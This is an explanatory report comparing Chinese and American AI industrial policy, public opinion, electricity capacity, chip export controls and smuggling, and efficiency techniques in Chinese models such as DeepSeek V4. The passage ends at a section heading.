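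Press reports differ on how many people in Public First's 11-country poll thought China was ahead in the AI race. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a clear majority for China in each country. But *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, puts the share in Canada, Britain and France at 40 percent or more, which could mean that China was the most common answer there without having a majority. Only 23 percent of Germans thought the United States was ahead. Public First did not run the poll in China.

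Chen (2026), in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, reports that more than 90 percent of respondents thought AI would transform the world. The poll measures reputation, since few people have compared the two countries' best models. Tests still put the American ones ahead by some months. Respondents may have been thinking of robots or cars, where China has a stronger claim to lead, or of news about cheap Chinese models.

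American answers show how unstable such opinions are. Just over half of Public First's American respondents put the United States ahead, and 24 percent put China ahead. In the same month, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found that 36 percent put China ahead, 12 percent put the United States ahead, 18 percent called it a tie and 33 percent were unsure. Pew's middle and "not sure" answers explain only some of the difference, because even if everyone who gave them had chosen the United States, China would still have 36 percent, compared with 24 percent in Public First's poll. Using chatbots doesn't seem to help people judge, since China's share was 36 percent among both users and non-users.

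China still trailed on trust in the Public First poll, which could lose it customers abroad, but the gap varies by region. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 percent trusted China. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. In Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, among other places, people trusted China more than the United States, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

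Trust in China matters less when a model is open-weight. A company in Malaysia or Germany can run Qwen on its own servers without sending data to China, although it can't easily check what Alibaba trained the model to do.

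## How the two governments direct and fund AI

China's central government sets the direction for AI, and local governments, state banks and state-owned companies supply much of the money. Local governments have raced to build data centers because Beijing has made AI a national priority and officials who want promotion need to show results. In the United States, private investors choose most projects, and the government influences them through taxes, permits and trade rules. Local voters can also block some projects, such as data centers in Ohio towns. Since 2025 the federal government has also bought shares in a chipmaker and restricted access to particular AI models.

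### From a plan in Beijing to a company's budget

The State Council's 2017 plan set the long-term goal of world leadership in AI. AI Plus, which followed in August 2025, is mostly about using AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) covers six fields, from science and industry to government and foreign cooperation. It calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It doesn't define this rate, so officials could easily claim to have met the targets.

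China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 puts AI at the center of economic policy. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points to practical measures: governments may buy or lease computing services, and small companies should get cheaper compute.

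Ministries then write targets for each industry. The *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets goals for 2027 of 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical uses. Provinces and cities add their own plans, and most of the funding instruments operate locally. Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Full Stack*, a RAND study, that support for AI exists at every level from chips to applications, including research grants, training and subsidized compute.

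Guidance funds are the best-known instrument. A government provides the first money, chooses the industries and hires professional managers, who seek more money from other investors. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND study (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), counts fewer than 100 such funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 in 2024.

Beijing launched its newest large fund, a national venture capital fund, in late 2025. The fund has 100 billion yuan, or about $14 billion, according to Leia Wang's article *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Officials hope it will draw a trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over its lifetime. Chan (2026) gave this target, about $138 billion, as the fund's size in testimony to a House committee. The fund invests in three regional funds of 30 billion to 47 billion yuan each, which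 invest in smaller funds that private firms usually run. Together, the regional funds hold at most 141 billion yuan, about a seventh of the trillion.

Cheap loans reach more companies. DiPippo and colleagues cite an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that below-market borrowing was worth more than 2 percent of Chinese firms' revenue in 2023, the highest share in any region studied. Triolo reports that some large banks now aim to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 percent. But Chinese banks tend to favor established borrowers, so this money does more for a factory buying machines than for a young AI lab with few assets.

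Local governments also give startups computing vouchers for data center time. FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, puts the typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000, while Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered to cover up to $1.1 million in costs. If an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour, the typical voucher pays for eight to 11 chips for a year, and Zhejiang's pays for about 60. That is enough computing for a small company to adapt an existing model, but not to train a frontier one.

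China's government offices and state-owned companies support domestic suppliers by buying from them. Since January 2026, domestic products have had a 20 percent price advantage in government tenders. If evaluators apply this by counting a Chinese bid at 80 percent of its price, a Chinese server priced at 120 yuan counts as 96 and beats a foreign one priced at 100. State-owned companies buy about ten times as much as government offices do. Beijing pushes them to try newly developed Chinese equipment and subsidizes insurance against its failure.

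Many companies then crowd into the favored industry, and most of them fail. Leia Wang writes that China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, about 40 percent of the world's total, and that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years. Very few of those companies can have been building their own models. Most were probably small firms selling products that used AI, so the figure is better evidence of how easily a company can call itself an AI company than of how China's labs have fared.

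### How much public money there is

DiPippo and colleagues put commitments to China's guidance funds at more than 13 trillion yuan by 2025, with roughly half invested. Leia Wang puts the funds' registered capital at 7.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2024. Both figures cover every favored industry, not just AI, and both exceed what the funds have spent. A 2023 study of 1,849 funds, which DiPippo and colleagues cite, found that only 26 percent had reached their target size by 2021, and only about a third had made any investments.

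According to Leia Wang, nearly a quarter of guidance fund money went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. A quarter of the 6.5 trillion yuan that DiPippo and colleagues treat as invested would be about 1.6 trillion yuan (some $225 billion) over more than two decades. The four American hyperscalers plan to spend more than three times as much in 2026 alone. Chinese state banks, state companies and research budgets also fund AI, but guidance funds don't give China a larger pool of money for it than the United States has.

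State funding matters because Chinese startups have few other sources of money. State-owned investors provided 82 percent of new money in Chinese venture funds in 2024. Foreign investors took part in deals that made up 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018, but only about 20 percent in 2023, as tensions with the United States rose.

The Chinese state is also short of money. DiPippo and colleagues show that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have leveled off or fallen since about 2022, and that procurement dropped from 4.1 percent of GDP in 2016 to 2.5 percent in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still describes Chinese intervention as broader than ever in its preface to Rhodium Group's *The Next Generation of Chinese Industrial Policy* (2026). Both can be right, because Beijing increasingly orders companies and banks to bear costs that it used to pay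 itself. When a state company must buy an unproven Chinese machine, for example, the cost doesn't appear in the government's budget.

### Electricity

China's clearest success is in electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency. Capacity is the most a plant can produce at one moment, and a solar farm produces nothing at night, so the ten-to-one ratio overstates how much more electricity China has gained.

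Solar makes up almost half of the Chinese total. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, writing for DigiChina, lists solar additions of 55, 88, 216, 278 and 315 gigawatts for 2021 to 2025, or about 950 in all. The table converts capacity into average output by assuming what share of its capacity each kind of plant produces over a year. It also assumes that the other 1,050 Chinese gigawatts are split evenly between weather-dependent plants and other plants. The assumed share for wind and solar is higher for the United States than for China because American wind and solar farms are generally in windier and sunnier places.

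| New plants since 2020 | Capacity | Average output as a share of capacity | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, solar from 2021 to 2025 | 950 GW | 14% | 133 GW |
| China, other wind and solar | 525 GW | 20% | 105 GW |
| China, coal, gas, hydro and nuclear | 525 GW | 50% | 263 GW |
| China, total | 2,000 GW | 25% | about 500 GW |
| United States, total | 200 GW | 30% | 60 GW |

The correction lowers China's advantage from ten to one to about eight to one. Even if every new American plant ran at 90 percent of capacity, as a good nuclear plant does, their combined average output would be 180 gigawatts, and China would still have added almost three times as much.

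Over six years, the American additions come to about 10 gigawatts of average output a year. At full power, Nexus Hubbard, the 6.4-gigawatt site in Texas meant mostly for Anthropic, would use nearly two-thirds of one year's additions, compared with about 8 percent of a year's additions in China. This is why American developers compete for grid connections and voters worry about their bills, while Chinese data centers rarely wait for power.

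How much this advantage helps China in AI depends on chips, and China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. Cheap power makes it easier to rely on Chinese chips, which use more electricity for the same work. If China obtained many more chips, its power supply would let it use them quickly, whereas an American company with the same chips might have to wait for a grid connection.

Planning explains only part of China's solar growth. The 2021 power shortages gave Beijing good reason to build ahead of demand, but Wallace notes that solar growth far exceeded what the previous Five-Year Plan called for. Much of the growth came from manufacturers that expanded until they could make about 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, more than three times what China installed in 2025. This overbuilding gave China cheap panels but left manufacturers with too few customers.

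### Duplication, price wars and debt

China has also overbuilt data centers, and has gained less from it. A national plan called Eastern Data, Western Computing was meant to put them in western provinces with cheap land and power. Leia Wang reports that companies and local governments proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside those provinces. Developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Many centers have stood idle or run at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, leaving many chips unused even though China is short of them.

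Local incentives explain much of this. CSIS estimates that 80 percent of the competition for government support takes place at the local level. Local guidance funds usually have to invest within their own territory, so a city with no promising chip company backs a weak one instead of a strong one in another province. Officials also change posts every three to five years, and a half-empty data center counts toward promotion while a research project that might succeed in ten years does not.

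Funds pass their time limits down to the companies they invest in. The national venture fund has a horizon of up to 20 years, but the private managers who ultimately invest the money want it back much sooner. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a stock market listing by a set date. If a fund invests 50 million yuan at 8 percent interest and the company misses a five-year deadline, the company owes 73 million yuan, though it may have spent the money on chips and salaries. In about two-thirds of deals with the clause, the founder is personally liable too. These terms make the investment resemble a loan and discourage the long, uncertain research that the funds are supposed to support.

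Price wars follow because so many companies sell nearly the same thing. In electric vehicles, for example, some 500 ventures started between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink. Total profits in the industry fell by 33 percent from 2017 to 2024, according to CSIS, even though Chinese companies were selling far more electric cars by then. In AI, competition among the many new models cut the price of using them by more than 90 percent. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called this competition a significant waste of resources, especially computing power. Humanoid robots may be next, with more than 150 manufacturers entering the market within two years.

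Beijing has begun a campaign against what officials call "involution", meaning ever fiercer competition for shrinking returns. It has tightened approval of new data centers and drafted a ban on selling below cost. Leia Wang reports that observers doubt the state will push hard, because low prices also spread the technology and help the surviving companies sell abroad. If the state measures success by adoption, it can accept losses that investors can't.

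Local debt may limit this spending more than any campaign. Guidance funds relied on income from land sales and on companies that local governments set up to borrow for them, and both sources collapsed when the property market slumped after 2020. Many local governments pledged money they could not deliver. Central rules from January 2026 forbid funds from creating disguised local debt and require yearly reviews of their investments. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether the rules improve investment, and note that earlier reforms had ambitious goals and uneven results.

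Investors also have good reason to doubt that support will last, and a factory worth building with ten years of subsidy may lose heavily if the subsidy ends after one. CSIS finds that 34 percent of supported industries receive help for only a year, while 24.5 percent receive it for more than a decade.

### What companies fear from Beijing

The Chinese government can punish technology companies as well as fund them. After Jack Ma fell out of favor in 2020, regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in 2021 and turned to other internet companies. They investigated the ride-hailing company Didi as it listed in New York, removed its apps from app stores and forced it to delist. Founders learned that a favored company could quickly lose the government's support. The crackdown also drove investors away, as did American restrictions and earlier Chinese financial rules, and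 by 2024 venture capital fundraising in China had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade.

State entities have bought "golden shares" in ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others. These stakes of 1 or 2 percent carry special rights, such as board seats or a veto, that give the state far more influence than its investment alone would. DiPippo and colleagues think such political involvement brings companies into line with state priorities but may make their business decisions worse.

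Pressure to buy domestic chips is the clearest example of the drawback of state direction. A Chinese lab that switches from Nvidia to a domestic chip has to rewrite software and train more slowly, while the chipmaker gains revenue and a demanding customer who finds its faults. No single lab would choose to do this, since the benefit goes to the whole country, but the state can make all of them do it. The lost training time matters more if the race is decided in the next two or three years, and an independent chip industry matters more if it lasts decades. Chan and colleagues describe the same trade-off between near-term progress and resilience to sanctions, and they criticize Beijing's allocation of AI chips among companies as inefficient.

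*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017 as the leadership's view of the country's technological and economic position changed. Policy on AI currently favors growth. But the founders of DeepSeek or Moonshot AI can't be sure this will last, and success itself could lead the government to bring back controls.

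### American industrial policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focuses mostly on removing obstacles. Chorzempa sees striking similarities to China's latest plan, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, call for faster adoption and welcome open models. The largest difference is the role of the state. Washington wants less regulation, while Beijing wants to organize national computing networks, a data market and a supply of parts that does not depend on the United States.

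On the day the plan was released, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available. The order helps projects waiting for a federal environmental review, but resistance to data centers in 2026 was mostly local, and the order does not help a developer whose rezoning request a county board has rejected.

Tax breaks are worth more. The tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. Companies get the same total deduction sooner, which works like an interest-free loan from the government. On $100 billion of servers, at a tax rate of 21 percent, the deduction saves $21 billion in tax at once instead of $4.2 billion a year for five years. At 8 percent interest, having the money early is worth about $2.9 billion.

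If servers make up 65 percent of the $730 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to spend this year, the tax benefit would be about $14 billion. That is as much as Beijing has put into its national venture fund, which is meant to last up to 20 years. The $14 billion is an upper estimate, because the older law already allowed some deductions early and some of the servers are abroad. Still, the federal government supports AI on a large scale without choosing projects, with the largest benefits going to the companies that spend the most. States add their own tax breaks, such as Texas's sales-tax exemption, and compete for data centers much as Chinese provinces do.

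In August 2025, the US government moved closer to the Chinese model by taking a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that Washington had already promised. CSIS objects that the United States is picking winning firms, which could limit competition and misdirect capital, whereas China usually supports a whole sector and lets firms compete. A government that owns part of Intel also has a reason to steer customers towards it. But no other American-owned company makes advanced processors in its own factories, so Washington had no domestic rivals to support. The stake is much larger than a golden share but gives the government no board seat.

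The United States moved further towards state direction in late 2025 with the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy combines federal scientific data and supercomputers with private-sector AI. *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the mission a shift to the kind of national mobilization that Washington had long criticized.

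The White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. The foundation pays for much of the country's university research in computing. Congress rejected most of the cut, but universities can't easily hire researchers for five years when their main funder might lose half its money in any year. China's central government, by contrast, raised its science and technology budget by about 8 percent in 2025, to 1.24 trillion yuan, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025).

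### The order against Anthropic

The strongest evidence for calling Washington unpredictable is its order of June 12, 2026, that Anthropic suspend access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. Mythos 5 is a more powerful version with fewer safeguards, which only selected customers could use.

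The US government's order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 did not cover American users, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the law firm knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

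The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. It said other public models could do the same. Anthropic is an interested party, and officials may have known more than they disclosed. But the timing supports Anthropic's complaint about process, because ten days earlier Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary system for vetting new models before release.

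The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a limited group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Four days later it relaxed the controls on both models. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test new models before release and to assign research teams to work on the government's security concerns. Other developers might reasonably wonder how voluntary the vetting was. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

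American companies now have some reason to worry about arbitrary government orders, but less than Chinese companies do. Anthropic publicly criticized the order within hours and had its models back in 18 days. Investors bought its shares in November, so they evidently didn't expect the government to ruin the company. Dan Wang also thinks American entrepreneurs have less to fear from their government than Chinese ones do.

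The damage may be greater abroad. A bank in Germany that had built a service on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington. Neither government could have switched off an open-weight Chinese model that the bank had downloaded. One short interruption probably won't change many contracts, but a second would give foreign customers a strong reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve.

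### Whether coordination helps with AI

Electric vehicles are the best precedent for those who expect Chinese industrial policy to succeed in AI. The waste was enormous, but in 2025 China's BYD overtook Tesla as the largest seller of battery-electric cars, selling about 38 percent more. Leia Wang expects AI could follow the same path, with too many companies, falling prices and then strong exports. The policy suited cars because engineers understood the basic technology, companies improved by building more cars, and when most of them closed, the survivors could hire their engineers and use their suppliers.

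Chips have been harder for China. Its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 683 billion yuan over three rounds, or nearly $100 billion at the exchange rates of the time. That is almost twice the $52.7 billion in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidizes chipmaking. The first round reported a 125 percent return between 2014 and 2019, which is unusually successful for a guidance fund, although its senior managers later came under investigation for corruption. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, Chan told Congress, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. Some of that gain came from better Chinese chips, and some came from both governments' restrictions on what Nvidia could sell. The remaining obstacle is making advanced chips in large numbers without the best foreign machines. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China,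 a research firm, writes for DigiChina that the state can do little more to speed up this kind of engineering.

Developing frontier models resembles chipmaking more than carmaking because progress depends on one scarce input, which for AI is advanced chips. Many carmakers can enter a market without using up the supply of steel. But if China had 100,000 advanced chips and divided them equally among 130 developers, each would get fewer than 800, too few to train a leading model. Beijing could give all the chips to one lab instead, but it would have to pick the right one. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and few officials in 2023 would have chosen it over Baidu or Alibaba. Chan and colleagues credit private companies with most of the growth in Chinese AI, although they think state support has made the industry more competitive.

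AI also changes faster than electric cars. China's electric-car industry had about ten years to go from a crowded market to dominance, and a good car design sells for several years. A leading AI model may be outdated within about six months, so a subsidy that takes two years to pass through three levels of funds pays for something the market no longer wants.

Coordination helps more with what AI depends on, such as electricity and rules. A company can't run driverless taxis, for example, until the law allows them. Angela Zhang of the University of Southern California points out in the DigiChina collection that Chinese robotaxis had spread to more than 20 cities by March 2026, compared with six in the United States, although American companies started testing years earlier. Zhang attributes this to a hierarchical state that can quickly align laws, permits and local trials once it considers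 an industry strategic, but adds that slower democratic systems may better protect safety and individual liberty.

Coordination could help AI itself most by getting more work out of existing chips. The new Five-Year Plan continues a national network that sends computing jobs to underused data centers, and it encourages companies to move to large cloud providers. About 28 percent of Chinese computing is done in the cloud, by one official estimate that Schaefer cites, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. If data centers running at 25 percent of capacity reached 50 percent, they would do twice as much work with the same chips. That would help with serving customers more than with training, because training a large model requires thousands of similar chips close together, and many of China's idle chips are scattered among small sites.

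## How Chinese firms compete with fewer chips and lower prices

China can build power plants quickly and press its companies to share data centers, but it can't buy the best AI chips or make many good ones itself. Chinese AI firms have responded by designing models that need less computation, charging little for them and giving many of them away. This has won them users around the world, but it may not make up for a large gap in compute, because American firms can use the same methods on far more chips.

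### How large the gap is

The United States began limiting what China can buy before the AI boom. The first Trump administration stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from supplying Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips. It also kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its best chipmaking machines. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the limits to sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China, and tightened them in 2023 and 2024.

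Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This ratio of just over seven to one agrees with Dan Wang's estimate.

The gap is wider when chips are counted by owner instead of by location. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. All Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, a ratio of 14 to 1, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. Including them would raise the Chinese share to about 7.5 percent and cut the ratio to between nine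 and ten to one. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Neither Chinese share includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

### Why Chinese factories can't fill the gap

Chinese companies held 41 percent of their home market for AI chips in 2025. According to Chan, Huawei accounted for about half of that share. The figure is a better measure of Nvidia's lost sales than of China's computing power, because Chinese factories produce few advanced chips and those chips are weak.

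A chip factory uses light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use light of a very short wavelength and can usually print the finest patterns in one pass. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has only older machines, which use a longer wavelength and can't print such fine patterns in one pass. It therefore splits each fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. Every extra pass takes machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. Each pass must also line up almost perfectly with the one before, so more chips are faulty.

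Manufacturing flaws also limit the size of a chip. If flaws fall at random, the share of silicon pieces without one is e^(−DA), where A is the area of the piece and D is the number of flaws per unit of area. If a factory averaged one flaw per five square centimeters, 26 percent of 665-square-millimeter pieces would be flawless, compared with 45 percent of 400-square-millimeter pieces. Huawei's main chip of 2025 used two pieces of about 665 square millimeters, and its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI suggests that Huawei probably switched to smaller pieces to improve yields.

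Smaller pieces hold fewer transistors, and SMIC's best process fits half as many into each square millimeter as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to. At the lowest precision, Huawei's Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion operations a second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. Huawei's lower price makes up for some of this. If the Huawei chip costs about $20,000 and the Nvidia chip $40,000, Nvidia offers about 3.4 times as much raw speed per dollar. Nvidia's chip moves data in and out of memory twice as fast, so at those prices the two are equal per dollar on that measure.

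The tightest limit on China's AI chip production now is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, half of them with a slower kind of memory and only about 240,000 with high-bandwidth memory made in China.

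Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips, each far more powerful than Huawei's. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Other Chinese chipmakers add to the national total, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. The smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei will supply less than half of what China would need to double that in 2026.

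### Where Nvidia's sales to China stand

The Trump administration has changed its policy on AI chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On December 8, 2025, it announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the most powerful AI chip Washington has ever approved for China.

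Beijing then held back the H200. Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chips, according to TIME. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. American licenses allow each company up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but most must stay outside the mainland.

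Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the third quarter and has since stopped shipping them. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company's sales forecast includes none. If each chip cost $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000 that quarter, equal to 9 percent of Huawei's output for the year.

Chinese firms may also be getting chips through smuggling. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Epoch AI regards the difference as consistent with smuggling, though trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons. Chinese firms also rent American chips in other countries, which the United States restricted in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*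 (2026), a data center now needs an American license to use advanced chips for "significant" computing for companies headquartered in China. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses for the chips themselves.

The rule took effect on November 19, so it is too early to measure its effect. It could hurt ByteDance and Tencent, which have to keep most of their H200s abroad. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, notes that many in Congress had called remote access a loophole in the earlier controls.

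### Getting more work from each chip

Chinese labs rely on five methods to get by with less compute. Labs elsewhere use them too, but Chan argues that efficiency is more central to research in Chinese labs because they have so few chips.

**Mixture of experts.** An ordinary "dense" language model uses all of its billions of parameters, or weights, to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The amount of computation depends on the parameters used, while the capacity to store knowledge depends more on the total. The chips must still hold every expert in memory, because any of them might be needed for the next token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for V4 Pro, the larger of its two V4 models. Even at half a byte each, these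 parameters fill 800 gigabytes, more than six Ascend chips with 128 gigabytes each can hold.

DeepSeek's V4 model uses sparse attention to reduce the computation and memory needed for long texts. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier text. Ordinary attention compares every new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length, and the chips must keep data on all the earlier tokens in fast memory. Sparse attention makes only the comparisons likely to matter. In some layers, V4 merges the data on neighboring tokens into single entries, compares each new token with the most relevant entries, and keeps full detail only for the most recent text. In other layers, it merges much larger groups and compares each new token with all the merged entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on a text of a million tokens, V4 needs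 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the memory for earlier text that V3.2, the previous model, needed.

Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text gets. This summary loses detail, and Moonshot AI combines linear layers with more conventional ones.

**Low precision.** Developers usually train models with numbers of 16 or 8 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values but halves the memory compared with 8 bits. Rounding a finished model can make it worse, so Moonshot AI and DeepSeek simulate the rounding during training, which lets the model adapt to it. DeepSeek's V4 stores the numbers in its experts in 4 bits each. DeepSeek concedes that this saves no computing time on existing chips, though future ones could run the operations faster.

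Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Nvidia's standard unit joins 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384, and its newest system, due at the end of 2026, will join 8,192. On paper, those 8,192 chips equal about 1,200 Nvidia B300s. At that size, Huawei can't link every chip to every other at full speed, so data moving between distant chips travels over shared connections that may be crowded. Mixture-of-experts models suit such a system fairly well, because spreading the experts over many chips produces mostly tiny messages. Huawei's clusters also use more electricity than comparable American systems, which is less of a problem for China. Clusters don't increase the number of chips in the country, so a lab that uses 8,192 chips for one job leaves fewer for others.

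Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale without permission, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns. Brookings considers distillation only a partial explanation for Chinese progress, since Chinese labs also publish innovations that American researchers recognize as real. DeepSeek also distills its own models. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all.

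### DeepSeek V4 Pro in numbers

V4 Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, or about 3 percent. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes about 98 billion operations. Training takes about three times as many per token, and DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The table compares V4 Pro with an imaginary dense model of the same size, and assumes an H100 rents for $2 an hour and reaches a sixth of its peak speed of about 2 quadrillion operations a second.

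| | V4 Pro | Dense model of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Operations per token | 98 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Chip time per million tokens | 5 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Chip rent per million tokens | $0.16 | $5.33 |
| Chip-hours to train on 33 trillion tokens | 8 million | 264 million |
| Chip rent for training | $16 million | $528 million |

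With 10,000 chips, training would take about a month for V4 Pro and three years for the dense model. This comparison overstates V4 Pro's advantage, because a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would probably be more capable. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites a fairer small-scale test, in which a mixture-of-experts model beat dense models trained with six to seven times as much compute. The estimate also leaves out attention over long texts, the later stages of training and all experiments before the final run.

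SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* repeats the popular claim that DeepSeek made R1 for less than $6 million. That figure was DeepSeek's estimate for V3, the model on which it built R1, and it covered only the rent of chips for the final training run. DeepSeek excluded earlier research and experiments, and this omission caused much of the confusion about R1. The figure isn't comparable with the cost of an American data center, because it covers about two months' use of some chips, while the data center's cost includes buying many more of them.

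Chinese firms also charge customers much less. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek's list price for V3.2 was $0.42 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's for GPT-5 was $10, about 24 times as much. According to Brookings, V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 on complex reasoning. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price gap comes from computing costs and how much from profit margins. Higher prices help American firms pay for research, while price wars keep Chinese firms' margins thin.

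The price of a finished task also depends on how many attempts it takes. If each attempt succeeded as often as on CAISI's unpublished programming test (44 percent for V4 Pro and 78 percent for GPT-5.5), V4 Pro would need an average of 2.3 attempts per success and GPT-5.5 would need 1.3. At a twenty-fourth of the price, V4 Pro would still be far cheaper, provided that someone can easily check the results. But success rates vary by problem, and a model may never solve the hardest ones however often it tries.

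### Why Chinese firms give models away

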